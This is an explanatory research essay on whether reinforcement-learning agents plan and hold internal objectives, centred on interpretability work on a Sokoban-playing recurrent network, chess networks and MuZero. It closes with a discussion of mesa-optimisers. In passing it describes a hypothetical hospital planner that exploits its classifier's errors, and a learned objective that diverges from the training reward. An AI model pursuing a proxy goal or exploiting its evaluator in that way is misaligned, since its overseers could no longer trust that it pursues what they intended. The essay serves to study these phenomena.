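Memory between steps makes it easier to compute a policy, because a recurrent network can save an unfinished calculation and continue it at the next step. The Sokoban agent whose planning is best understood is a recurrent network. Language models can gain time by writing out their intermediate work. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* describes a model trained to write out a search tree as text, and another version in which a model guides a separate tree search. Search made the models considerably stronger at games including chess and Hex.

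Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth on small versions of their chess network, keeping the number of parameters constant. The networks solved 54.7 per cent of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5 per cent with 4, 79.5 per cent with 8, 81.3 per cent with 16 and 79.5 per cent with 32. This is roughly what one would expect if the network worked through successive steps, but depth can also help in other ways, and increasing it from 16 to 32 layers did not improve the score.

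### Do small agents need an objective?

These disadvantages matter most for small agents. A commenter on Arun Jose's post *Trying to isolate objectives* expected most toy models to have no explicit objective. The commenter argued that an objective is useful only to an agent that already has some search process, and that until then simple heuristics, or "shards", "should suffice—especially in small training regimes". The term comes from Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning builds up many influences on behaviour, activated by particular contexts, rather than one overall objective.

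Other participants looked for tasks that would require an agent to compute its policy. One suggested problems that only search can solve. Chess might qualify, but its rules never change, so a version with varying rules would be better for isolating an objective. In the maze, the equivalent would be varying the goals as well as the layouts. Another participant doubted that even such a task would make a small network search, because a fairly complex heuristic might do better than the weak search it could run.

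The disagreement can be tested. As one comment pointed out, if large-scale reinforcement learning produces agents that search, it should do so even on a toy problem such as solving randomly generated mazes.

### Switching a planner on and off

DeepMind's program MuZero has a built-in planner that researchers can switch off. MuZero learns a transition model, a value function and a policy network that proposes actions, and combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search chooses the program's actions, and the policy network learns to imitate those choices.

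In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained several variants on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, video games and the control of simulated bodies. The scores below are scaled so that a randomly initialised policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
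|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to learn) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing what the policy network should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the test | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from planning during training. In a further comparison that left out Go, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points. Such search helped strongly only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Deep search was often unnecessary in training too, since looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

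In most of these tasks, then, a network that could already imitate good plans would gain little reward by learning to plan for itself. This is evidence that training favours stored policies when test conditions resemble training. It does not prove that MuZero's policy network stores its policy, because any computation inside the network still runs when the tree search is switched off.

Hamrick and colleagues found only modest gains from planning in new situations, where it should have more to offer. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned transition model helped very slightly, and performance fell sharply once the agent simulated more than 125 futures per move. A perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes. Search also depends on the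 value function and policy network, and if these fail to generalise, a good transition model can't make up for it.

Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, tested planning on simulated walking robots. Planning helped most when a robot had to reach thousands of different target poses, which resembles the maze with many goals. But they also trained a policy that performed just as well without planning at runtime. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the planner's data did not reliably produce such a policy, so they also trained it to copy the planner's actions. A wide range of goals makes planning more useful, but a network with enough capacity and the right training can still store the results of planning.

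### What chess networks learned

Chess has a vast number of positions and an objective that never changes. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without explicit search was rated 2299 in their tournament, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero reached 2292 without search and 2858 with 400 rounds of tree search. Networks can learn much of what search finds, but search at runtime still makes them considerably stronger.

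Ruoss and colleagues also found a weakness to be expected of a program without a lasting plan. In a winning position, several moves may receive the highest possible score, so the program could start on one route to checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes fail to win. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose among the moves in such positions.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead inside Leela's policy network, which keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied Leela's activations for the altered position into its calculation for the original, one square at a time.

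If Leela looks ahead, its choice of move should depend on the square where it will land on the move after the one it is choosing. Replacing the activations for that square in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares with no obvious role, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, identified the later move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

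Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles in which simple heuristics were likely to fail, so they showed that training can produce look-ahead, but not that Leela uses it for most moves.

Cruz's evidence that Leela considers alternatives comes from 609 positions in which Leela gave two lines of play about equal probability. Disrupting a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. But one important part of the network was much more active when checkmate was near, and Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

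*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies how learned preferences override look-ahead by reading off the move that Leela would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions, but in 68.3 per cent of them the network switched to a quiet move. Adjusting a late layer's activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

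The puzzle positions most likely never came up in training, so a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games carried over to rare positions where it was wrong. A faulty training objective does not explain the mistakes, because when the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training data on the same puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1 per cent of its effort to the correct move.

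### Is there a separate place for the goal?

Even a network that plans need not keep its goal in one place. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope distinguish two views in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Under *goal realism*, an AI system has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. In some versions, this goal sits in a "goal slot" whose contents one could change without making the rest of the system less competent. Under *goal reductionism*, which they favour, the system learns many heuristics that particular contexts activate, and people talk about its goals just to describe the resulting patterns.

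They also argue that goal slots take extra capacity, quoting Beren Millidge's point that a fully separate system must learn and keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal but could matter for another. The maze supports this when the goal is fixed, because the planner stores 320 entries when 64 would be enough, but it supports the opposite conclusion when any square can be the goal. A realist can also point out that people take on many different goals in their jobs and work out how to achieve them, so a general ability to pursue goals is sometimes worth the extra capacity.

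Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective might not determine what a system does. They imagine a hospital program in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The program's behaviour depends on the proposals as well as the classifier. If it considered an enormous number of plans, it might choose one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating.

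The program may still have an internal objective, since the classifier is a separable part and replacing it would change which plan the program selects. But a researcher who found the objective would still need to know about the proposals to predict the program's behaviour.

Experiments with real planners support this. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with one that tried every action and relied on the value function, without guidance from the policy network. Performance fell sharply, even with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, the agent did substantially worse than the policy network alone, apparently because the value function was unreliable for actions the policy seldom took.

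Byravan and colleagues gave a planner the true reward and a perfect simulator of a humanoid robot that had to reach target poses. The planner scored at most 11 when its candidate actions were proposed at random. Random actions without planning scored 9, and a well-trained agent scored about 730. Proposals learned from a successful agent raised the planner's score to 178, although they contained no information about the target.

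Leela has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, and one might try to read its objective from that output. In 97.0 per cent of the puzzles in which Leela abandoned the correct move, this output rated the correct move more likely to win than the move the policy chose.

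## Does a small Sokoban-playing agent plan?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes or push two at once. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Other mistakes only show up later, for example when a box on the nearest target blocks the corridor to the other targets.

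In the version that researchers use to test agents, each level has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 playing area. The agent gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gains 10 for finishing the level and receives a small penalty for every step. A short-sighted agent will rush to collect the first reward of 1 and may miss the 10 for finishing. A program generates so many levels (900,000 for training alone) that a table of memorised solutions doesn't help with new ones.

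### Three layers, run three times

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, to play Sokoban. An LSTM is a standard recurrent network with a memory. In this convolutional version (ConvLSTM), the memory is a grid matching the board, and the network updates each square from its neighbours using the same weights everywhere. The most studied version of the DRC, DRC(3,3), stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times per move. Each run is called a *tick*. The network can therefore repeat a step of a calculation within one move and continue it on the next.

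The network outputs only move probabilities and an estimate of future reward. It has no built-in information about how Sokoban works, no simulator and no tree search. The model-free training method makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than estimated.

### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and play better when given more time to compute.

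The DRC did all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of unseen levels, a large feed-forward network solved 96 per cent, and I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model, solved 84 per cent. After 20 million steps, the DRC solved 80 per cent, the feed-forward network 14 per cent and I2A 21 per cent. When the training set was reduced to 10,000 levels, the DRC's success rate was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

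To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers forced the agent to stand still at the start of a level while its network kept running. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a gain of 4.7 per cent from six such steps. When the agent failed a level that it could solve with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

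Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent also gains time to think by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Most of these cycles begin within the first five steps of a level, before the agent has done anything irreversible. Forcing the agent to think for six steps removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with a wait of the same length, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these agents did more of their stalling by standing still. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theory that fits this behaviour, in which an action that changes only the agent's internal state can still be worthwhile if it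 improves a later choice.

Elaborate heuristics could produce all of this. A rule such as "don't push a box against a wall unless there is a target along it" works as well with seven boxes as with four. Heuristics can also take time to apply. Each layer processes only a square's immediate neighbours in detail, so information about a distant wall's exact position takes several ticks to cross the board, and an agent that paces may be waiting for its network to finish recognising the position. Gains from extra computation are not unique to Sokoban agents either, since *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies can improve significantly with more computation and the same number of parameters.

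Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly. The answer hardly matters for predicting how well an agent plays, but it matters a great deal for finding an objective inside the network.

### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues examined the activations of their DRC(3,3) network, which solves 97.3 per cent of unseen levels. They set three requirements for planning and looked for a different kind of evidence for each. The activations should contain a plan, the plan should change in ways that suggest the agent is evaluating it, and editing the plan should change what the agent does.

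The researchers guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and defined two facts about each square. *Agent approach direction* records whether the agent will step onto the square again during the level and, if so, from which side it will next arrive. *Box push direction* records whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction it will next do so. Each fact takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill in the correct values only after the level had ended.

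They trained linear probes to predict these values from the activations, and baseline probes to predict them from the raw board. The smallest probe takes as input the 32 activations that one layer holds for a single square, and has 160 parameters. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the five values equal weight. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the right answer for most squares is "never".

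| What the probe receives | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Final layer, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Final layer, 3-by-3 patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The baselines are needed because a probe is a trained classifier and might itself work out the agent's route from the walls and boxes, though these probes are too small to do much of that. Giving the probe a wider view doubles its score on the raw board but adds little to its score on the activations, so the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

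Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten moves. Probes for the list did only slightly better than their baseline, even though each had 10,240 parameters and received a whole layer as input. The plan that the small probes recover contains directions for squares on the board, but not when each move will happen.

### How the plan changes

If the agent computes this map step by step, the map should improve with time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each one. The decoded plans became better at predicting the agent's later behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same improvement when the agent paced in cycles. These cycles tended to begin when the decoded plan was poor, with an F1 score of 51 per cent against 68 per cent at comparable moments.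 The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them.

In individual levels, the maps grow as lines of arrows that extend forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel form of *bidirectional search*, a method that looks for a path from both ends. Some plans change as they develop. In one level, the decoded plan started with the shortest route for a box, along a corridor, then switched to a longer one. The shorter route would have failed because the agent needed to get underneath the box at the far end to push it up, and the box would have blocked the way there. In another level, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one.

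The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists of examples that the researchers picked out and interpreted. The agent may have rejected the route because it predicted that the corridor would be blocked, or a learned rule may have erased arrows that lead into corridors of that shape.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evaluation more directly and did not find it. They define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Their probe for the value of a plan failed, and they found no sign that the agent held rival plans at the same time. The thinking time a level needed also did not correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense. It may instead use heuristics to improve a single plan. *Path Channels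 and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explores this possibility by examining the network's weights.

Both teams find a plan in the activations that improves with more computation. They disagree about whether anything in the network compares outcomes, which is the part of planning that would require an objective.

### Forcing the longer route

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would follow. A linear probe has a direction $w_k$ in activation space for each value $k$, and the researchers added that direction to the activations $g_{x,y}$ at a chosen square:

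$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and an arrow to the square where the long route begins. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with directions from random probes, scaled to a similar size.

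| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sometimes worked too, presumably because any large disturbance on the short path can push the agent off it, but their success varied enormously from one random probe to another. The trained probes were far more reliable. The researchers also decoded the plan again after the edit, and in the examples they show, a new route appears that continues through squares they had not edited. We would not expect a complete detour in the activations before the agent walks it if "never" had only acted as an invisible wall for a policy that reacts one step at a time.

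Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test than handmade levels with two clear options. They used a more precise method to edit plans at 24,000 points in levels from the hardest standard set. Edits to the box directions changed the box's movement as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any that did not obviously get the box stuck. Edits to the agent's own directions worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases. The plan for the boxes therefore seems to drive this agent's behaviour, and the agent may work out its own path largely from that plan. When the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it.

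### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode the plan and how many more medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures rose together, and the agent benefited reliably from extra time only once its final layer represented the plan well. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because almost everything about a network improves early in training. The evidence is stronger because the copies that solved more levels with extra time also had decoded plans that improved during that time.

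Together, the probes, the edits and the training record are strong evidence that this agent forms plans and acts on them. It has no separate transition model, but Bush argues in *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* that its grid of activations serves that purpose well enough, because the grid represents both the agent's future moves and their effect on the boxes.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether a team of AI research agents could rediscover some of these findings. Chung is also one of Bush's co-authors. They gave the team a trained Sokoban network and no internet access, and asked whether the network plans. The team recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 findings. It did better on the findings from probing than on the rest, and did not find the bidirectional pattern. The paper may have been in the training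 data of the language models the team used, although other research systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

### Other networks and other tasks

Sokoban suits the DRC unusually well. The board is a grid, a move affects only neighbouring squares, and the network's memory has the same layout. This shared layout also made the plan easier to find, because the researchers knew which activations to match with which square.

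Bush and colleagues report preliminary results for a 24-layer ResNet, a feed-forward network with no memory between moves. Its plan for the boxes becomes easier to decode up to about layer 10, and its plan for its own movements up to about layer 16, as if it planned the boxes first. Editing the plan could steer this agent too. The researchers show its plans forming in four Sokoban levels, and in two of them it had no workable plan by layer 10.

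They also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probing for agent approach direction revealed little. After some experimenting, the researchers could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they were unsure exactly what the network represents, and they report no edits. A shorter horizon makes sense in a game with moving ghosts. But a failed probe can't show that an agent has no plan, because the researcher may have guessed the wrong form for the plan.

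Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) ran a less grid-bound test in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. They built ForageWorld, a survival game based on the benchmark Craftax, in which an agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the area around it, and patches of food run out and slowly refill. The researchers trained an ordinary recurrent network with a model-free method. The agent first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to patches it had found, preferring those it had visited recently and those where it had seen more food. A linear decoder could use the agent's activations to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

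In a 2026 post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan call this a strong indicator of planning. The evidence is much weaker than in Sokoban. The researchers compared the decoder with the agent's average displacement, not with a prediction from its current position. In a walled arena, current position alone helps predict later position, because an agent at the edge will probably be nearer the middle later. They had also trained the network to report its own position as an extra task, and without that task the decoder did no better than chance. They did not test whether editing the decoded positions would change where the agent went. They also note that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent moving towards food has planned its route, is deciding from moment to moment or is following a simple heuristic.

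*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies probes to the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigates a grid. The best probe predicted the next move 66 per cent of the time, but no probe predicted all of the next five moves more than 7.3 per cent of the time. Guessing all five would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves, but only a coarse outline of a plan.

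## How does the Sokoban agent plan, and where is its objective?

A probe can show that the Sokoban agent's activations contain a plan, but not how the network produces the plan or why the agent takes one route over another. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning algorithm from the weights of the DRC(3,3) network used in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study. They presented the work at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent has close counterparts of a transition model and a value function. It reliably takes short routes, but the researchers found nothing in its planning machinery that scores a route by its length.

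### A grid for each direction

Each of the network's three layers stores its activations in 32 *channels*. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The team inspected all 96 channels and could explain most of them.

| Type of channel | Number | What strong activation on a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave the square in the channel's direction |
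| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of such movements in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The 59 channels in the first three rows, called the *path channels*, hold the plan. To read the plan for a box, one finds the direction whose channel is active on the box's square, moves one square that way, and repeats from the new square.

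The network uses separate channels for the near and the distant future, because a single map of directions can't represent two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose one box will move right across a square and another will later move down across it. Until the first box crosses, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel, and a long-term channel stores "down". Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

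The plan for the boxes also guides the agent's path. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the network copies the box's path into the agent-movement channels with a shift of one square. Those channels also compute how the agent can reach the box. The next-action channels then pick the direction on the agent's current square and pass it to the output.

### Growing a path from both ends

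A convolutional network updates its channels with *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values on and around it. Most kernels here cover 3 by 3 squares.

The encoder kernels, which link the picture of the board to the channels, start the paths. For example, they activate the box-right channels on squares to the right of a box and on squares to the left of a target. This creates a short path segment leading away from each box and another leading towards each target.

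*Plan extension kernels* lengthen these segments. Let $R_{x,y}$ be the activation of a box-right channel in column $x$ and row $y$, counting rows from the top, and let $D_{x,y}$ be the same for box-down. A simplified version of the update, which leaves out the other directions and the network's internal gates, is

$$R'_{x,y} = R_{x,y} + \alpha\,(R_{x-1,y} + R_{x+1,y}) + \beta\,(D_{x,y-1} + D_{x+1,y}) - N_{x,y}.$$

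The term $R_{x-1,y}$ extends a path forwards, because a box pushed right from the square to the left lands on this one and can continue. The term $R_{x+1,y}$ extends a path backwards from a target. The terms with $\beta$ let a path turn a corner in either direction. $N_{x,y}$ stands for the negative contributions that stop a path from running into a wall, past a target or back through a box.

The weights for straight extension are larger than those for turns, so $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ and a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model because they encode where a push moves a box. The kernels also explain why plans grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, as Bush and colleagues had seen with their probes.

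### Dropping dead ends

The extension kernels also remove paths that run into walls. Walls produce negative activation, which the kernels spread along a path just as they spread positive activation.

The researchers followed the process in a specially built level of 20 by 20 squares. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn. It went straight on because the weights for that are larger. It then met a wall, turned and met another wall. Negative activation from the second wall spread back along the path to the junction and weakened the straight-on direction. The path then took the turn instead and joined the one growing from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the planned path went straight through the wall.

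They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had faded sharply beside a square with negative activation. Reversing the sign of that activation kept the plan from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The short-term result is less informative because negative activation in those channels has other uses, including choosing between routes.

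### Two equally good routes

In one of the team's test levels, a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down and then right or right and then down. Both routes are visible in the channels by the second tick of the agent's first move, and the activations for "down" and "right" are about equal on the box's square. Over the next few ticks the extension kernels fill in both routes, but by the third tick of the second move the activation for "down" is stronger on the box's square and the one for "right" is weakening.

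This happens because the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another wherever they overlap, while each reinforces itself. The team calls the mechanism *winner-takes-all*. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how it breaks a tie. Let $d$ and $r$ be the activations for "down" and "right" on the box's square, and let each update be

$$d' = 1.5\,d - 0.4\,r, \qquad r' = 1.4\,r - 0.4\,d,$$

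with results kept between 0 and 1. If both start at 0.5, they become 0.55 and 0.50 after one update, 0.75 and 0.42 after three, and 1 and 0 after six. The only difference between the two directions is that "down" reinforces itself slightly more. In the real network, too, the self-reinforcing weights are stronger for "down" than for "right", and this decides the tie.

When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The 2024 study had found no sign that the agent held rival plans at the same time, and tentatively concluded that the agent did not search. In this level, however, the agent represents two alternatives and discards one.

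### How well the account holds up

To test whether the path channels carry the plan, the team erased their memory of earlier moves by replacing their activations with those the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting from a blank state. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The difference in channel count explains only part of this gap, because doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

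The researchers also edited channels at 10,000 points in play to make the agent take a different move. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits with the 2024 study's box probe. The margins of error overlap, so this is a modest gain at best. The difference was much larger for the agent's own movements, at 53.2 per cent compared with 20.7 per cent. The agent-movement channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included many moments when it was.

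A harder test of the account is whether it can explain a failure and suggest a repair. The network solves the junction level at 20 by 20 squares but fails on versions of 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. The channels show why. It trained only on small boards, and on large ones the activation fades as a path grows, so paths die out after 10 to 15 squares. The team multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the channels by 1.2. The paths then reached further, and the network solved the 40-by-40 version. (Its usual output layers accept only boards of the training size, so on larger boards a small probe chose the moves from the final layer's activations.)

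The repair works only within narrow limits. In the main text the team reports that a factor of 1.4 solved the 40-by-40 level, but in an appendix they report success with 1.2 and show the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. At 1.4 the network could no longer backtrack, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the path channels' kernels, worked less well.

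Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed short- and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels. Most also showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. In the original network, this pattern was present after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, within the early period in which Bush and colleagues saw plans become decodable in their own network.

Much remains unexplained, including how the agent decides to leave one box partway and work on another, as it sometimes does to save walking. It is also unclear why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan it picks. Some of the unlabelled channels seem to matter on difficult levels. The results come from one network design and one game, but five networks had the same structure, so the algorithm is unlikely to be an accident of one training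 run.

### The objective in the channels

Part of the agent's objective is easy to find. Entity channels mark the targets, and the encoder starts backward paths at them. A planner that connects boxes to targets pursues most of what the training reward encouraged.

The path activations also behave somewhat like the action values $Q(s,a)$ of a conventional agent. Each square has an activation for each direction a box might leave it, and the agent usually pushes the box in the direction with the largest activation. A wall at one end of a path lowers the activations at the other end, much as a bad outcome lowers the value of the actions that lead to it.

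However, path activations only loosely resemble conventional action values. An action value estimates future reward, while a path activation results from neighbouring squares repeatedly strengthening or weakening one another. The network also handles each box separately, so no path activation gives the value of the whole position. In their conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they have identified "sort of a value function", which is a fair description.

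The repair on large boards was to multiply the kernels by 1.2, which let the agent solve levels it had failed. Multiplying every action value in a table by 1.2 would not change the best action. Scaling the kernels does change the agent's behavior, because the strength of an activation affects how far a path can grow as well as which path wins. The agent therefore uses the same numbers to represent its preference and to plan.

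### The missing step cost

Training also penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels do not capture the length of a plan at all. A planner with that penalty in its objective would subtract 0.1 from a route's value for each step.

The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because the shorter route connects first. If each path grows by one square at both ends in every round, a 7-square route connects after 4 rounds, while a 13-square route would need 7. By then, the winner-takes-all mechanism has already strengthened the shorter route and begun to erase the longer one.

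The team used this to make the agent choose the longer route. They built a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares on the left or one of 7 on the right. Before the agent began, they wrote both routes into its activations, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both routes, and the agent chose the longer one because its final stretch let it reach the target with stronger activation. When they instead left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the agent chose the shorter one.

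| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

The longer route takes at least six more pushes, which reduces the training reward by at least 0.6 more. The total lengths were the same in both versions, and only the amount left to complete had changed. A planner that subtracted the penalty for each step would have chosen the 7-square route both times.

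This test used a single handmade level with activations that the agent would not have produced by itself. It shows that the competition between routes can ignore their length, but it doesn't show that length never matters in the network. On very large boards, for example, long routes may be at a disadvantage, but only because their signal fades before the path connects.

The penalty for each step may have left other traces in the weights. To push a box around a corner, the agent must take at least two extra steps to reach another side of the box. Larger weights for straight extension than for turns therefore tend to increase reward, even though they don't store the size of the penalty. The agent's habit of rushing may be another trace. *Pacing outside the box: RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban*, a 2024 post from the research organisation FAR AI, points out that solving fewer levels more quickly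 can earn more reward when every step is penalized.

The step cost probably does appear in one place, the estimate of future reward that the network outputs alongside its moves. An accurate estimate has to fall as the remaining route gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes it by counting the active squares in the path channels. But the agent's moves don't depend on this estimate, so a researcher who took it for the agent's objective would find a step cost that the planner doesn't use.

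### Is the agent a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist, because they can point to one and identify its planning process and learned value function. An earlier candidate, a type of network that in effect performs linear regression on the examples in its input, was hardly an agent. They regard the missing step cost as a harmless case of a learned objective that differs from the training reward.

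Whether the Sokoban agent counts as an optimizer depends on which part of "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) one takes as the definition. The strict definition requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective function. The agent fits the search requirement well, because it forms alternative routes, abandons those that fail and selects among the rest.

A commenter on the 2024 post doubted even that much, suggesting that extra thinking time might help only because it lets the network extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper feed-forward network would. The evidence was then mostly behavioural, and one of the researchers told another reader that the network was a really good candidate but that it remained to be seen how good. Later work on the weights largely resolves the commenter's doubt. The network does extract features with repeated convolutions,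 but those convolutions extend routes, pull them back from dead ends and make them compete.

The second half of the strict definition is harder to satisfy. The target channels represent where boxes should go, but they don't score plans. The path activations help select plans, but they are also the plans, and no separate function takes a finished plan and returns a score. Hubinger and colleagues gave TreeQN as an example of a neural network optimiser. It has a built-in tree search that calculates the value of each action, which is much closer to the strict definition than anything in the Sokoban agent.

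The same paper also defines the mesa-objective more loosely, as whatever criterion the mesa-optimiser uses to select between possible outputs. Hubinger gave a similarly loose definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, calling it the actual objective that a model might end up pursuing. The Sokoban agent meets this looser definition. Its criterion is roughly "connect each box to a target, and keep the connection that forms first and most strongly".

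One argument for the looser reading is that the strict one would probably exclude people. Hubinger and colleagues use human brains as their main example of mesa-optimisers, but nobody has found a part of the brain that explicitly stores an objective function and scores plans with it. The concern behind the concept also still applies under the looser reading, because a system can competently pursue something other than its training reward even if it doesn't store its goal as a formula.

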